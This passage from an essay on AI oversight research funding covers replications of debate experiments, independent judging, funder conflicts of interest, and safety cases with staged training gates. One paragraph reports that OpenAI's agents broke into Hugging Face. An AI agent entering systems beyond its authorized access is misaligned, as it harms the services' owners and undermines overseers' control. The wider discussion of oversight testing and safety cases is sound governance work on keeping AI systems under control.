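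If researchers could earn money from null results, some would produce worthless ones by running tiny or careless experiments. The funder should therefore choose which results to check instead of waiting for applications, and require a sample size, registered in advance, that is large enough to detect a useful difference. It can start with results that a laboratory plans to rely on, or that two teams have reported differently. Good researchers may still prefer original work, because it does more for their careers. Higher pay and a promise of publication would help, and a replication is a sensible first project for someone new to the field.

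Coefficient Giving would do better to run the replication part of the reserve itself, or to give it to a group with no stake in debate, than to leave it to Resolution. Resolution has the expertise to choose replications well, and its grant already includes a small budget for regranting, which it plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure the community shares. But Irving co-wrote the original case for debate, so a critic would have reason to doubt a list of replications that he had approved.

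### Judges who don't hold the grant

In the Alignment Project, researchers at the institute spent about four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and a panel independent of those researchers then assessed the revised versions. Separating the two roles is a good rule, because anyone who has spent a month improving a plan will probably want it to succeed. But each funder in the coalition, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, could also score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined after the application deadline and supplied about a fifth of the money. There is no evidence that any company used its position to block awkward research, but the rules should make that impossible.

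Money can also compromise a judge indirectly. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds one of them, Redwood Research. Berger expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

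The worry is reasonable, although the projected $40 billion a year is very uncertain and most of it would go to other causes. A finding that oversight doesn't work could delay a model and lower a company's value, shrinking the fortunes that fund such research. Funders can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the people who judge the results several years of money in advance, so that an unwelcome finding can't cost them next year's budget.

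Judges with no connection to the work are much harder to find. Irving proposed debate, helped write the safety case based on it, was chief scientist of the institute that ran the Alignment Project, and now leads the best-funded nonprofit working on the subject. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, runs Redwood and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. This is a problem even if nobody has acted improperly. In a field this small, the people best able to judge a result have often worked with those who produced it or hope to work with them.

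Much of the judging doesn't need such rare expertise. Choosing a good test of debate takes someone who knows the method well, and both supporters and critics should take part. Deciding whether a registered result has crossed a registered threshold is closer to an audit. A statistician or an experimental psychologist could do it and would have no stake in the result. The few independent specialists could then concentrate on choosing the tests.

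### Safety cases before frontier training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. If laboratories adopted this rule, whether they could keep training their most capable models might depend on oversight research. At present a mixed result changes very little, because supporters of debate can keep working on it and developers can keep training. Under the rule, developers would have to show that an oversight method works before relying on it, and a mixed result would usually not be enough.

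A mixed result wouldn't necessarily stop a training run, because a developer can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that containment would stop it, without mentioning debate. As models become more capable, these arguments become harder to make, and the developer has to rely more on the claim that training has made the model trustworthy. That claim needs evidence about how well anyone could supervise the training.

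Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs an error rate for research reports that nobody can fully check, and today's evidence would not support one. A developer could cite Kenton and colleagues' experiment as a reason to include a critic in training, but not to justify such an error rate.

Nobody can test a model before the training run that produces it, so the developer has to extrapolate from earlier, weaker models. The existing experiments are hard to interpret because they require the same extrapolation from small gaps to large ones. Training in stages would make the extrapolation smaller. A laboratory could stop at agreed points, measure whether its overseers still find planted errors, and continue only if they pass. This works like a funder's gate, except that the laboratory holds back a training run instead of a grant.

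A company under pressure to resume training would be tempted to choose its evidence after seeing the results. To prevent this, it could register its planned experiments and passing marks before the run and let an outside judge rule that the case had failed. In February 2026 Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in the British government's announcement that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". OpenAI could apply this principle to its own training by paying for such teams through a fund it does not control.
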